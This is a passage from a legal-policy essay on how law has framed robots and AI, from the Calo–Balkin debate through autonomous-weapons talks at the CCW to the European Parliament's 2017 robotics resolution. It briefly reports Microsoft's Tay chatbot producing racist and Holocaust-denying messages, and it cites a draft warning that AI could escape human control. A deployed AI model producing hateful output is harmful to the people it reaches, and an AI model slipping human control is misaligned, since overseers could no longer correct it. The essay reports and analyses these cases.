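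The explanation fits the project's history. RoboLaw had started with bionics, its coordinator had robotics laboratories, and three of its four cases concerned healthcare, where the EU had a policy interest because of ageing. The team could have chosen these cases without deciding that software agents were unimportant. A team with different engineers might well have chosen a trading program, which RoboLaw's broad definition would have allowed. RoboLaw is therefore fairly good evidence that the robot framing influenced which examples researchers worked through, but poor evidence that they were unaware of software.

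### The study for the Parliament

Two days after the release, the researchers presented the guidelines at the European Parliament. The legal affairs committee had organized a workshop on five subjects that might need its attention during the 2014–2019 term, including robotics. The committee later drafted the 2017 resolution.

Bertolini and Palmerini took the same approach in their study for the workshop. They argued that no definition could cover everything people called a robot, because the word came from science fiction and had no technical meaning. They offered a definition only for description, and it included machines with "an intangible nature–such as a software or program". Their examples included Watson, an IBM program that could give a first assessment of a patient's condition. They told the committee that it should not try to write general "laws of robots", which they regarded as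 an exercise in science fiction.

Yet their discussion of liability covered driverless vehicles, prostheses, surgical robots and personal care robots, the same four subjects as in the guidelines. They suggested changing insurance law for driverless vehicles and creating a no-fault scheme for prostheses, which would compensate victims without requiring them to prove that anyone was to blame. For personal robots, they thought it might even make sense to recognize the machine as a legal person, as the law does with a corporation. Members of the committee thus had a definition that covered software, but all the worked examples were physical devices.

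Bertolini and Palmerini also asked for early action, arguing that choices made in 2014 would be hard to reverse. They did not want restrictive laws, which they thought would drive development abroad. Much of the study is about how the law could help useful robots reach the market, and in this it resembles the South Korean statute it cites.

### Humanoids and the trouble with definitions

Defining a robot remains difficult. Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, all of whom had worked on RoboLaw, argued in 2017 that a robot's key feature is that someone can program it to carry out a task. In their view, a robot need not be autonomous, have a physical body or look human. Their definition includes softbots, but they accepted that it also includes traffic lights. A statute that used it would cover far more than its drafters wanted.

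In November 2025, Senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons introduced the *Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. It would bar federal agencies from buying humanoid robots from companies with ties to China and certain other countries, bar contractors from using such robots in federal work, and require reviews of some foreign investments in American makers. The bill defines a humanoid robot as a machine that is at least partly autonomous, uses integrated AI, has a body that simulates the human form, can perform tasks associated with human activities, and understands spoken or written commands.

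The bill's condition about the body is hard to apply. It mentions a head, torso, arms and legs, "or any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) points to robots with two arms and a wheeled base, which people in the industry sometimes call "mermaids". A court would have to decide whether such a robot has a human silhouette. Another bill, the GUARD Act of 2026, covers robots that move on two or four limbs, so it excludes mermaids and robots with six legs.

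The Foundation for American Innovation suspects that legislators use a robot's shape as a stand-in for its autonomy, partly because the international standard on robot terms gives them little help in measuring autonomy. It has published its own classification, with definitions for legislators to copy into bills, which may produce better robot laws. But some dangers don't depend on a robot's shape, or even on its being a robot. If a Chinese company's warehouse robot with legs could send pictures of a government building to Beijing, so could a wheeled version with the same cameras, software and internet connection, and so could a phone or the building's security system. A law about that danger might do better to start from data and remote access.

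### Delivery robots and Waymo

Rules that apply to a machine because of where it goes have had more practical success. Delivery robots use pavements, which cities have long regulated. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) describes a trial in Chicago, where by mid-April 2026 more than 4,300 people had signed a petition to pause the robots. Over a quarter of them also reported incidents, including collisions, injuries and blocked wheelchairs. Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from pavements and bike lanes. Los Angeles allows them but limits their speed and weight and requires their operators to share data.

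Moe and Andrews argue that cities seldom need new "robot laws" because they can often use permits like those for food carts, along with existing rules on access for disabled people. They do find a gap in the rules for fleets. Their definition of a robot requires a body, which makes sense for a study of streets.

Moe and Andrews's main example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025 a fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treated each dark junction as a four-way stop, as the rules required, but many also asked the company's remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. There were too few staff to answer, and cars stopped in the road, blocking junctions and hindering emergency crews. Waymo later disclosed nearly 1,600 stoppages, and workers had to retrieve 64 cars by hand. California had some of the country's most developed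 rules on driverless vehicles, but had written them largely for single vehicles. Moe and Andrews found no rule for hundreds of cars that run the same software and fail together. They suggest requirements like those for telephone companies, which must have backup power and plans for restoring service.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wants federal rules for robotaxi companies' remote staff, including standards for their training and certification. She and Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, have also argued that the companies should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

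California has proposed regulations that would require each company to write a "safety case", which sets out its claims about the safety of its system and the evidence for them. According to Moe and Andrews, outside experts could audit a safety case and try stress tests the company had not considered. By contrast, New York City asks companies that test driverless vehicles for little more than their word that they follow good industry practice. Testing one car would probably not have revealed the problem in San Francisco, because each car followed the rules for dark traffic lights. A safety case could cover the whole fleet and the remote staff it depends on.

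## The dispute over whether a body matters in law

Calo's proposal for a robotics commission assumed that robots raise distinct legal problems. He defended this assumption in 2015 in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, and Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, answered him the same year. Both thought machines with their own rights and duties were a long way off. They disagreed about whether a body makes a machine special in law, or only seems to because of rules American courts and Congress had already made for software.

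### Calo's argument

Calo thought lawyers could learn from the history of cyberlaw, the law of the internet. In his view, a new technology has a few essential qualities that set it apart from earlier technologies, and these determine which legal disputes it causes. For instance, the internet connected people cheaply over any distance, so American courts soon had to decide whether a company could sue a Californian website owner in Pennsylvania. Calo expected robots to cause different disputes because they have different essential qualities, which he called embodiment, emergence and social valence.

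His argument about embodiment starts with software failures, some of which are inevitable because computers run programs written by many people and nobody can test every combination. American courts chose to protect software companies from liability for these failures, partly through the economic loss rule, which bars many negligence claims when there is no injury or damage to property. In 1994, for example, a federal appeals court relied on the rule to reject Transport Corporation of America's claim against IBM over lost data. Congress added another protection in 1996, when it stopped courts from treating websites as the publishers of what their users write.

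Calo believed that courts and Congress could be this generous because only information was at stake. A robot runs on the same kind of code but can break someone's arm, and the economic loss rule does not bar claims for bodily injury. Courts had already allowed claims when faulty software physically hurt people. Congress would also find it harder to protect robot makers than websites, because the 1996 law rested partly on free speech, and injuring a bystander is not speech. Calo therefore expected the compromises that had protected the software industry to break down as robots spread.

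He used "emergence" to mean useful behaviour that nobody predicted. He preferred the word to "autonomy", which suggests that a robot makes its own decisions. Emergence is a problem for courts because negligence usually depends on what a defendant could have foreseen, and sometimes on who was in control. If a barrel rolls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a court can presume that the warehouse owner was careless, provided the owner had exclusive control of the barrel. A patient harmed during hospital treatment involving several robots may be unable to show that anyone had exclusive control, because the manufacturers and programmers may each have had some.

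Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots somewhat as they do to living things. Calo repeats a report that a bomb-disposal soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled robot. American law can compensate someone hurt while rescuing a person, but not someone hurt while rescuing a possession. Calo asked whether this distinction would still make sense if people predictably became attached to machines, and he thought the law would need a category halfway between person and object.

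Calo needed a boundary between robots and other computers, and he based it on whether a system acts on the world. He did not count a system as a robot if it only presents information in a form people can understand. He treated the difference between informing and acting as a matter of degree. Some cars warn a driver who is drifting out of the lane, and others make the steering wheel resist, which is closer to acting. He also made an exception for some systems without a body. He imagined a room in which a program projects a walking human figure, senses and talks to visitors, and orders takeaway food on credit. He thought it would be somewhat arbitrary to deny that such a system acts.

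### Balkin's reply

Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, objected to the idea that a technology has essential qualities, because people keep finding new uses for it and these uses change what lawyers consider important about it. Thirty years earlier, he noted, someone might have said that the essential feature of a mobile phone was making calls away from home. In 1991 anonymity and crossing borders might have seemed essential to the internet, but by 1999 filtering and surveillance were growing concerns.

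Balkin found the word "embodiment" misleading, because a laptop also has a body and can break a toe if somebody drops it. Calo's real concern was harm caused by a robot's programming. Balkin argued that programs that respond to their surroundings can cause physical, emotional or financial harm. In his view, physical harm stood out to American lawyers only because judges had limited liability for financial harm and Congress had protected online services.

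The economic loss rule supports Balkin's position, since it depends on the kind of loss and not on the kind of machine. If a delivery robot runs into a parked car and does $5,000 of damage, the car's owner can sue for negligence. If the same robot breaks down in front of a café and costs the café $5,000 in lost business, the rule will probably bar the café's negligence claim, although the robot has a body in both cases.

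Balkin argued that robots and AI programs lie on a continuum, because designers can combine their features in many ways. A learning program can adjust the heating, unlock a gate, sell shares or defame somebody. He worried that if lawyers treated the capacity for physical injury as essential, they might in practice overlook the diversity of these systems, or try to describe every harm as if it were physical.

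### Trading algorithms

Share-trading programs, which Calo had raised himself, were an awkward example for him. High-speed ones buy and sell without waiting for a person to approve each trade, so by his definition they probably act, much as the imaginary room does when it orders food. They are also emergent, and Calo discussed the flash crash of 2010 under that heading, along with learning programs that might work out facts that would count as inside information if an investor knew them directly. But a trading program cannot physically injure anyone, and few people feel affection for one, so it has only one of his three essential qualities.

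Balkin pointed out that a trading program can do catastrophic damage by destabilizing a market, even though it has no body. Suppose a firm's program misreads some data and sells heavily, other programs follow, and an investor who has never dealt with the firm sells in the panic and loses $50,000. If she sues the firm for negligence, the economic loss rule will probably bar her claim, even if she can prove that the firm tested its program carelessly. She would have a much better claim if a carelessly tested driverless car did $50,000 worth of damage to her house.

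The investor would also have to prove that one program among many caused her loss, a problem Karnow had described in 1996. She would face this problem even if a court abolished the economic loss rule. Balkin and Calo largely agreed on this point. Balkin also accepted "emergence" as a better word than "autonomy", and added that unpredictability comes partly from the many companies and volunteers who write and change a system's layers of software.

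Calo could fairly answer that lawyers have to work with the rules they have, and that he had not ignored trading programs. But he also thought the most acute problems would come from systems that were both unpredictable and fully physical. That may be true of the claims courts are willing to hear, but the losses in a market crash can far exceed those in a car accident.

### The android fallacy

The law professor Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart raised a different concern in an essay they first circulated before the exchange between Calo and Balkin. They defined a robot as a constructed system that displays physical and mental agency but is not biologically alive. They warned lawyers to choose their metaphors carefully, because a metaphor can determine which rules a court applies to a new technology. Above all, they wanted lawyers to avoid comparing robots to people.

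They called this mistake the "android fallacy". As Herbert Burkert explained in a 2014 review for Jotwell, the more a robot looks and behaves like a human, the more people tend to believe it has free will, and the less responsibility they place on its designers. Smart described one reason for the mistake in Open Rights Group's *A really fancy hammer with a gun*. People expect a machine to respond the same way to the same input, but a robot may react to a half-degree change in temperature that nobody in the room notices, so its behaviour seems capricious. Smart thought even sophisticated robots would always be tools.

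The fallacy can also apply to software that has no body. When Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, it was trying to shift responsibility from itself to a program that existed only on a website. Balkin had predicted this kind of opportunism, expecting people to claim the benefits of what their machines did but stress the machines' unpredictability when something went wrong.

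Yet Balkin thought the law could sometimes treat a robot as a person rather than a tool. An employer is usually liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work, and some of those wrongs require a particular state of mind. A court might pretend that a robot had that state of mind in order to hold its owner liable. This would increase human responsibility, whereas Richards and Smart feared that treating robots as people would reduce it. The danger they identified is therefore narrower than their slogan, because it arises only when a machine treated as a person replaces a human defendant.

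Judges can also underestimate robots. Calo (2016), in *Robots in American Law*, examined half a century of cases and concluded that jurists on the whole had poor and increasingly outdated ideas about them. Some cases involved an actual robot, as when a court had to decide whether a salvage team "possessed" a shipwreck that it visited with an unmanned submarine. In others, judges used the robot as a figure of speech, writing that they need not be robots themselves or considering whether someone under another person's "robotic" control should escape punishment. A judge who thinks of robots as things that only follow orders may not expect one to do something its programmer never foresaw.

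### Cofone's scale from tools to people

In *Servers and Waiters*, Cofone (2018) thought that neither "tool" nor "person" suited most AI systems. He kept Calo's three qualities but treated each as a matter of degree, and he compared AI systems with things the law already has rules for. For example, a court that finds a system resembles a dog could start from the rules on dog owners and adjust them.

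Cofone also divided emergence in two. Unpredictability concerns what other people can foresee, and it helps decide whether a programmer or owner should pay. Agency concerns whether the system could itself respond to legal incentives, such as the threat of a fine. He rated the possible comparisons as follows:

| Comparison | Agency | Unpredictability | Social valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Very high | Very high | Very high |
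| Child | High | High | Very high |
| Wild animal | Low | Very high | Low |
| Domesticated animal | Low | Low | High |
| Company | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Tool | Very low | Very low | Very low |

He also considered embodiment, but decided that it does not help to choose the right comparison. If Congress taxed metal, he wrote, a robot's metal would affect its tax bill but would not become central to how the law should treat robots. He thought the same of the American distinction between physical and economic harm, which he said most civil-law countries do not make. He also noted that soldiers take risks to save some robots but shoot down drones without hesitation. Both machines have bodies, so the body alone cannot explain the difference.

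Cofone's real example was Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in 2016. Microsoft shut it down after sixteen hours because it had produced racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust, which is a crime in Germany. Tay had no agency, so punishing it would have been pointless. But its messages were hard to foresee, and Cofone thought the law should not treat Microsoft exactly as if its staff had typed them.

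Chatbots like Tay also expose a weakness in the scale. They have very low agency, high unpredictability and, for many users, considerable social valence, and no row of the table has that combination. Cofone argued that the best comparison depends on the legal question. A court might compare a chatbot to a wild animal when asking what the owner could have foreseen, and to something more human when asking whether a user was deceived. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the decision to the judge. The ratings are also Cofone's own estimates of what is true on average.

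### Experiments on how people respond

Experiments can test whether people treat robots as social beings, and whether a body is the reason. Some of Calo's own evidence already suggested that a body was unnecessary. He cited research in which people responded socially to computers and television, and a 1944 experiment in which they attributed social roles to simple moving shapes.

Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015), in *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, asked 101 people to hit a small toy robot with a mallet and timed how long they hesitated. The robot, a Hexbug Nano, looks like an insect, and it moved around for some participants and stayed still for others. Some participants read a story about "Frank", a friendly robot whose favourite colour was red, some read about an unnamed object that had once got out of the laboratory and had behaved oddly since,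 and the rest read nothing. Each of the six combinations of movement and story had 16 to 18 participants.

Participants who had read nothing hesitated for 3.5 seconds on average. Those who had read about Frank hesitated for 5.4 seconds, and those who had read about the unnamed object for 6.1. Movement made no significant difference, with averages of 4.8 seconds for moving toys and 5.1 for still ones. The result was clearest for still toys, with people hesitating for 6.5 seconds after reading a story and 2.6 seconds without one.

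People can hesitate to hit a robot simply because it looks expensive. To check for this, Darling and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire that measured how much concern they generally feel for others. High scorers hesitated for 6.4 seconds and low scorers for 3.6, so empathy probably explains part of the hesitation.

The overall effects of the two stories barely reached statistical significance, and a dislike of insects may have affected how some people responded to the moving toys. Every participant had a physical toy in front of them, so the experiment cannot show what a body adds. Still, the short written stories had a clearer effect than lifelike movement, which fits Balkin's view that social cues matter more than physical form.

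Experiments comparing physical robots with virtual ones have had mixed results. Darling and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Bainbridge and others, which found that a robot's physical presence made people more likely to perceive it, unconsciously, as a social partner. In 2020, Natarajan and Gombolay tested four robots, some more humanlike than others, in person and as virtual versions. According to the review *AI Apology* (2024), the pair found no statistically significant effect of physical presence on how human the robots seemed or how much people trusted them.

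That result is weak evidence that bodies make no difference. Natarajan and Gombolay themselves suggested that participants were not physically close enough to the robots and did not interact with them enough. The review adds that lost data, or using the same participants in several conditions, may have affected the result. A virtual robot still has a visible body on the screen, so comparing it with a physical robot is not the same as comparing a robot with a chatbot.

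Some roboticists still regard the lack of a body as a serious handicap. *Botson* (2026), which introduces a cheap social robot that runs on a large language model, attributes people's distrust of voice assistants to the assistants' inability to gesture or make eye contact. The paper describes the robot's design but does not test this explanation.

Chatbots can seem human and win trust without a body. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots across more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. Participants found a chatbot more humanlike and more trustworthy when it was friendly and when it appeared to understand their feelings. Competence increased trust but did not make a chatbot seem more human. The effects were stronger for personal subjects, such as relationship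 advice, than for objective ones. The experiment did not include a robot, so a body might still have strengthened these responses.

### Chatbots and AI agents since the exchange

Balkin was more right than Calo about social valence. He argued in 2015 that AI systems might seem alive because they speak, and that people have associated humanity with speech far more than with movement. His example was *Her*, a film about a man who falls in love with an operating system. The experiment by Kadambi and colleagues supports him, and so does the fact that many people who have never owned a robot readily took up chatbots as companions and advisers.

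AI agents have made the boundary between robots and other systems harder to defend. An agent that pays bills or runs commands on a computer changes the world directly, so it falls under Calo's exception for systems like the imaginary room. Calo deserves credit for the exception, but if it covers every AI agent, having a body matters little to the definition. Here too, Balkin's continuum is the better description. A model that only answers questions in a chat window can start making payments once someone connects it to a bank account, even though it still has no body.

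Calo's distinction between informing and acting remains useful when separated from the question of bodies. A bank customer whose chatbot misstates a bill can check the figure before paying, but if an agent has already paid the wrong amount, the customer has to get the money back. Information can also do serious harm. Air Canada's chatbot only answered a question, and the passenger lost money by relying on the answer. Someone who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine dose could suffer a physical injury, and the economic loss rule would not bar a claim for that injury.

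Calo's argument has held up better as an account of American law. The economic loss rule still makes it harder to claim for purely financial loss than for physical injury, and Balkin never denied this. The exception for negligent misrepresentation, which helped the Air Canada passenger, does not cover everyone who loses money because of a program. But robots are not the only source of pressure to change liability rules. The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers software whether or not it is part of a machine.

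There are reasons besides the economic loss rule to treat physical machines differently. A bank can sometimes reverse a mistaken payment, but money cannot fully undo a serious injury. A city can also keep delivery robots off its pavements because they have a physical location, but it has no similar way to keep out a program that runs on a server in another country. These differences justify particular rules about safety and access, but not using the robot as the model for all AI law, since a trading program or a bill-paying agent can do great damage without a physical body.

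## Autonomous weapons and military decision software at the United Nations

The robot framing entered international diplomacy through weapons. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report that urged governments to ban "fully autonomous weapons" before they were developed. Human Rights Watch (2012) described these as future weapons, sometimes called "killer robots", that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. It argued that they would lack the human qualities that help restrain soldiers from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. Matthias had already described a similar accountability gap for learning machines.

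### From "robots" to "weapons systems"

On 23 April 2013 a coalition of organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch (2013), which coordinated it, wanted a ban before investment, technological momentum and new military doctrine made the weapons impossible to stop. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report to the Human Rights Council on what he called "lethal autonomous robots". He asked states to halt work on the weapons through national moratoria while governments decided what to do about them.

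Diplomats took up the subject quickly. In November 2013, 117 states that were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The CCW is a treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The diplomats called their subject "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Within a year of the first report, the official name no longer included the word "robot", although campaigners and headline writers kept using it.

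The image of a killer robot probably helped put autonomous weapons on the UN agenda, much as Calo expected drones to do for privacy. But the US Department of Defense had issued a policy on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, and governments might have wanted talks even without the campaign.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The most detailed definition comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization with a special role in the laws of war. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, movement, shape or sound, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military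 vehicle. The user therefore doesn't know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

This definition covers many things that people wouldn't call robots. A landmine meets it, since the mine goes off under anyone or anything heavy enough. So do the guns that some warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, though these guns mostly run on simple rules rather than AI. Many of today's autonomous weapons do not move at all. But a self-driving tank falls outside the definition if a person picks its targets, because autonomous navigation doesn't count.

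A weapon can also become autonomous without any physical change. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, mentions weapons that could do so through a software update or a change in military doctrine. After such a change, a drone that used to wait for an operator's approval may no longer need it.

States have no common definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), as the UN's disarmament office acknowledges in *What are LAWS?* In 2023 France wanted to prohibit only "fully autonomous" weapons, which it understood as weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The monitoring group Reaching Critical Will reports that Article 36, a campaigning organization, called this a "fantastical and unhelpful" place to draw the line. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody commands,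 so a ban on it would barely restrict them.

Also in 2023, the parties to the CCW told their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. The group revised its draft, called the "rolling text", between sessions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology. The combination must be able to identify, select and attack a target without human intervention.

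Small changes in this wording can affect which weapons the definition covers. According to Reaching Critical Will, the chair explained in January 2026 that his team had added "functionally" and restored "identify". If a system must do all three things, a weapon whose target a human has already identified may fall outside the definition. "Functionally" seems to broaden the definition, because a launcher in a field and a program on a distant server can function as one system even though they are physically separate.

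The definition, in paragraph 25 of the draft report, was still in dispute in late summer. UNODA lists separate suggestions from the chair on the paragraph, dated 31 August 2026, and the ICRC (2026) urged states that month not to weaken or narrow it. A United Nations transcript of the September session records an explanation that a system still meets the definition if humans choose only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. On this reading, an officer who orders a drone to destroy any tank in a valley has not selected the specific target.

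### Software that proposes targets

Suppose an army wants to destroy hidden rocket launchers. It could send up a drone that circles for two hours and dives at the first vehicle with the right radar signature. Or it could run a program that combines satellite pictures, phone signals and social media posts and lists 40 buildings where launchers may be. An officer approves the list and the artillery fires. Only the drone is an autonomous weapon, even if the officer approves all 40 of the program's buildings in ten minutes.

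Programs of this second type are called decision-support systems. They fall outside the definition because they have no weapon attached and, more importantly, because a person makes the decision. In its answers to common questions, the ICRC explains that such software may feed information to a weapon system, but that this does not create an autonomous weapon "where there is a human decision-maker". If the army removed the officer and sent the list straight to automated guns, the software and guns together would probably meet the 2025 definition, even though the software would be unchanged and still have no body.

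The ICRC's 2025 submission describes decision support as one of the most widespread military uses of AI. For example, some armed forces use computers to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill. The best-known reports of software that proposes targets come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call reported that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike. The account relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Earlier that year an official of US Central Command told Bloomberg that image-recognition software had helped find targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that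 people checked its suggestions.

If the Lavender account is right, it describes what the ICRC's submission calls a "human rubber stamp", someone who launches an attack based only on the software's output. The submission connects this to automation bias, a tendency, especially strong under pressure, to rely on a machine even when other information casts doubt on its output. It also notes that a model trained on peacetime data can quickly become unreliable, because an enemy changes its behaviour once a war begins and tries to deceive whoever is watching. When several programs contribute to one decision, an error in the first can spread through the rest.

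Military decision-support software could also protect civilians by tracking where they are, recognizing the emblem on a hospital roof, or helping a commander choose a weapon that does less damage to surrounding houses. For this reason, the ICRC does not want a general ban on such software, although it does want one on autonomous weapons designed to target people.

### The gap, and the case that the law already covers it

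Some specialists think the argument over autonomous weapons has drawn attention away from military decision support software. Klaus made this point in *Transcending weapon systems*, published on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2024. On the same blog, Zhou and Greipl argued in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* that the way these systems work makes it harder for people to exercise judgement at all. If they are right, keeping a human in the process offers less protection than negotiators in the weapons talks assume.

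The evidence that military decision software was neglected is mixed. The ICRC's 2026 position paper on autonomous weapons expressly excludes decision support, but an ICRC paper first published in 2019 had named military decision-making as a concern alongside weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked for states' views on military AI in general, and the ICRC replied with detailed recommendations on decision support. Specialists knew about the software, but the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for a decade by then.

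There is a good argument for leaving the software out of the weapons talks, because international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, already applies to it. That law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions. The ICRC holds that humans must make these judgements and remain accountable for them, whatever tool they use. According to its submission, the duty to obey the law falls on the people who use a system and not on the software. This is close to attribution in contract law. An officer who approves a strike on a school cannot defend the decision by saying that a program listed the school as a target.

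A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states that have joined it to review the legality of new weapons and methods of warfare, under Article 36. The ICRC thinks these reviews must include decision-support software that is part of a weapon system or of the process for using one. A reviewer could then ask whether officers have time to check the software's suggestions, as well as whether the weapon is accurate. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

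Rules on human control could also cover military decision software. The experts' draft text would require "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. A government could apply the same standard to an officer who receives a list of targets from the software, and ask how much the officer knew and whether they could realistically have refused. Arguably, approving targets without real review does not count as human intervention, so an army that relies on such approval is operating an autonomous weapon. The ICRC does not seem to go that far, and the armies concerned would surely resist that argument.

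The reply shows that existing law applies to decision software and makes the officer responsible, but the law does not specify how long a check should take, how an army should test the software or what records it should keep. The ICRC tries to fill some of these gaps with 16 preliminary recommendations, which do not bind any state. It says that developers should let users challenge an output and should retest a system whenever its purpose changes. Armies should train users about automation bias and review what happened after an attack. They should never build such tools into the command of nuclear weapons, or let them send targets directly to weapons that attack people autonomously.

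Cyber operations are even further from the CCW's definition. The ICRC's submission describes AI tools that can find weaknesses in software and carry out harmful operations on their own. Such tools resemble software agents more than drones. The ICRC treats these tools separately from autonomous weapons and has asked states to consider whether existing law gives enough protection against them.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

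The parties to the CCW held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. The campaign counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

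The talks ended in failure shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) both attribute the failure to Russian objections. JURIST holds both Russia and the United States responsible. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

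The conference adopted a two-year mandate. In 2027 and 2028 the group of experts is "to elaborate by consensus" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The experts will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the new mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules, and the campaign thought the mandate too weak.

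The experts' mandate concerns weapons, and if they keep their working definition, the new rules will not cover a program whose suggestions a person approves, however quickly. This could give armies a reason to add an officer's approval to a system that would otherwise count as autonomous. The experts could prevent that by specifying what a person must know and do before an approval counts as an intervention.

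### American and Chinese statements on military decisions

A day before the Geneva decision, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who had just met in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with "SI", or superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026) report in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that he presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent's further condition that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

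China's account of the talks was more general. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

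Bessent's version is about decisions, so on its face it covers a program that proposes targets as well as a drone that attacks them. But it is an oral account of an unpublished agreement, and it does not define superintelligence, a major action or human involvement. A promise in these terms would allow an officer to spend only 20 seconds on each name, because that officer is still involved in the decision.

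## The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee heard RoboLaw's advice in September 2014 and set up a working group on robotics the next year. The group's main aim was to draft European civil law rules for robotics, according to *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study the committee commissioned. Mady Delvaux, a Social Democrat from Luxembourg, became the rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's report and guides it through the Parliament.

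Delvaux's draft is dated 31 May 2016. Six other committees gave opinions on it, and members proposed 926 amendments across the committees, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures. The legal affairs committee approved a revised text on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The full Parliament voted on 16 February.

### From the draft to the adopted text

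Delvaux's first version, *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (Delvaux, 2016), was bolder than the resolution the Parliament adopted, but it contained less about software.

| Subject | Draft of May 2016 | Resolution of February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within a few decades, with a threat to human control and survival | Possible in the long term |
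| A smart robot's body | "a physical support" | "at least a minor physical support" |
| EU agency for robotics and AI | The EU should create one | The Commission should consider one |
| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | The Commission should compare strict liability with another approach |
| Companies that use robots | Must disclose how many they use and what they save in social security contributions | No such duty |
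| Basic income | Member states should seriously consider it | Not mentioned |
| Works produced by computers or robots | The Commission should set criteria for copyright | No such request |
| Machine learning, algorithmic decisions, explanations of AI decisions | No provision | Recitals H and Q, paragraph 12 |

The draft did not mention machine learning or algorithmic decisions in its recitals (the numbered or lettered reasons at the start of an EU text) or in the paragraphs after them, which contain the requests. Other members added these topics. For example, Parltrack reproduces an amendment to another committee's opinion that praises machine learning for improving data analysis but warns about discrimination and decisions that people cannot understand. Recital H of the resolution has almost the same wording. The amendments therefore weakened the draft's robot framing.

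The amendments also removed the draft's starkest warning about AI. Delvaux had written that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare for this, it might threaten their ability to control their own creation and even "to ensure the survival of the species". *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), the version that went to the full Parliament, kept only the statement that AI might surpass humans "in the long-term". The liberal group asked for a separate vote even on that sentence, and the Parliament kept it.

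The deleted warning was about AI in general. The members who cut it had read it, so they cannot have missed the idea because of the robot framing. They may have found it too speculative for a text on civil law, or too alarming. In its place they added a demand that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and asked for research into long-term risks. But they did not explain how anyone might lose control or what the Commission should do about it.

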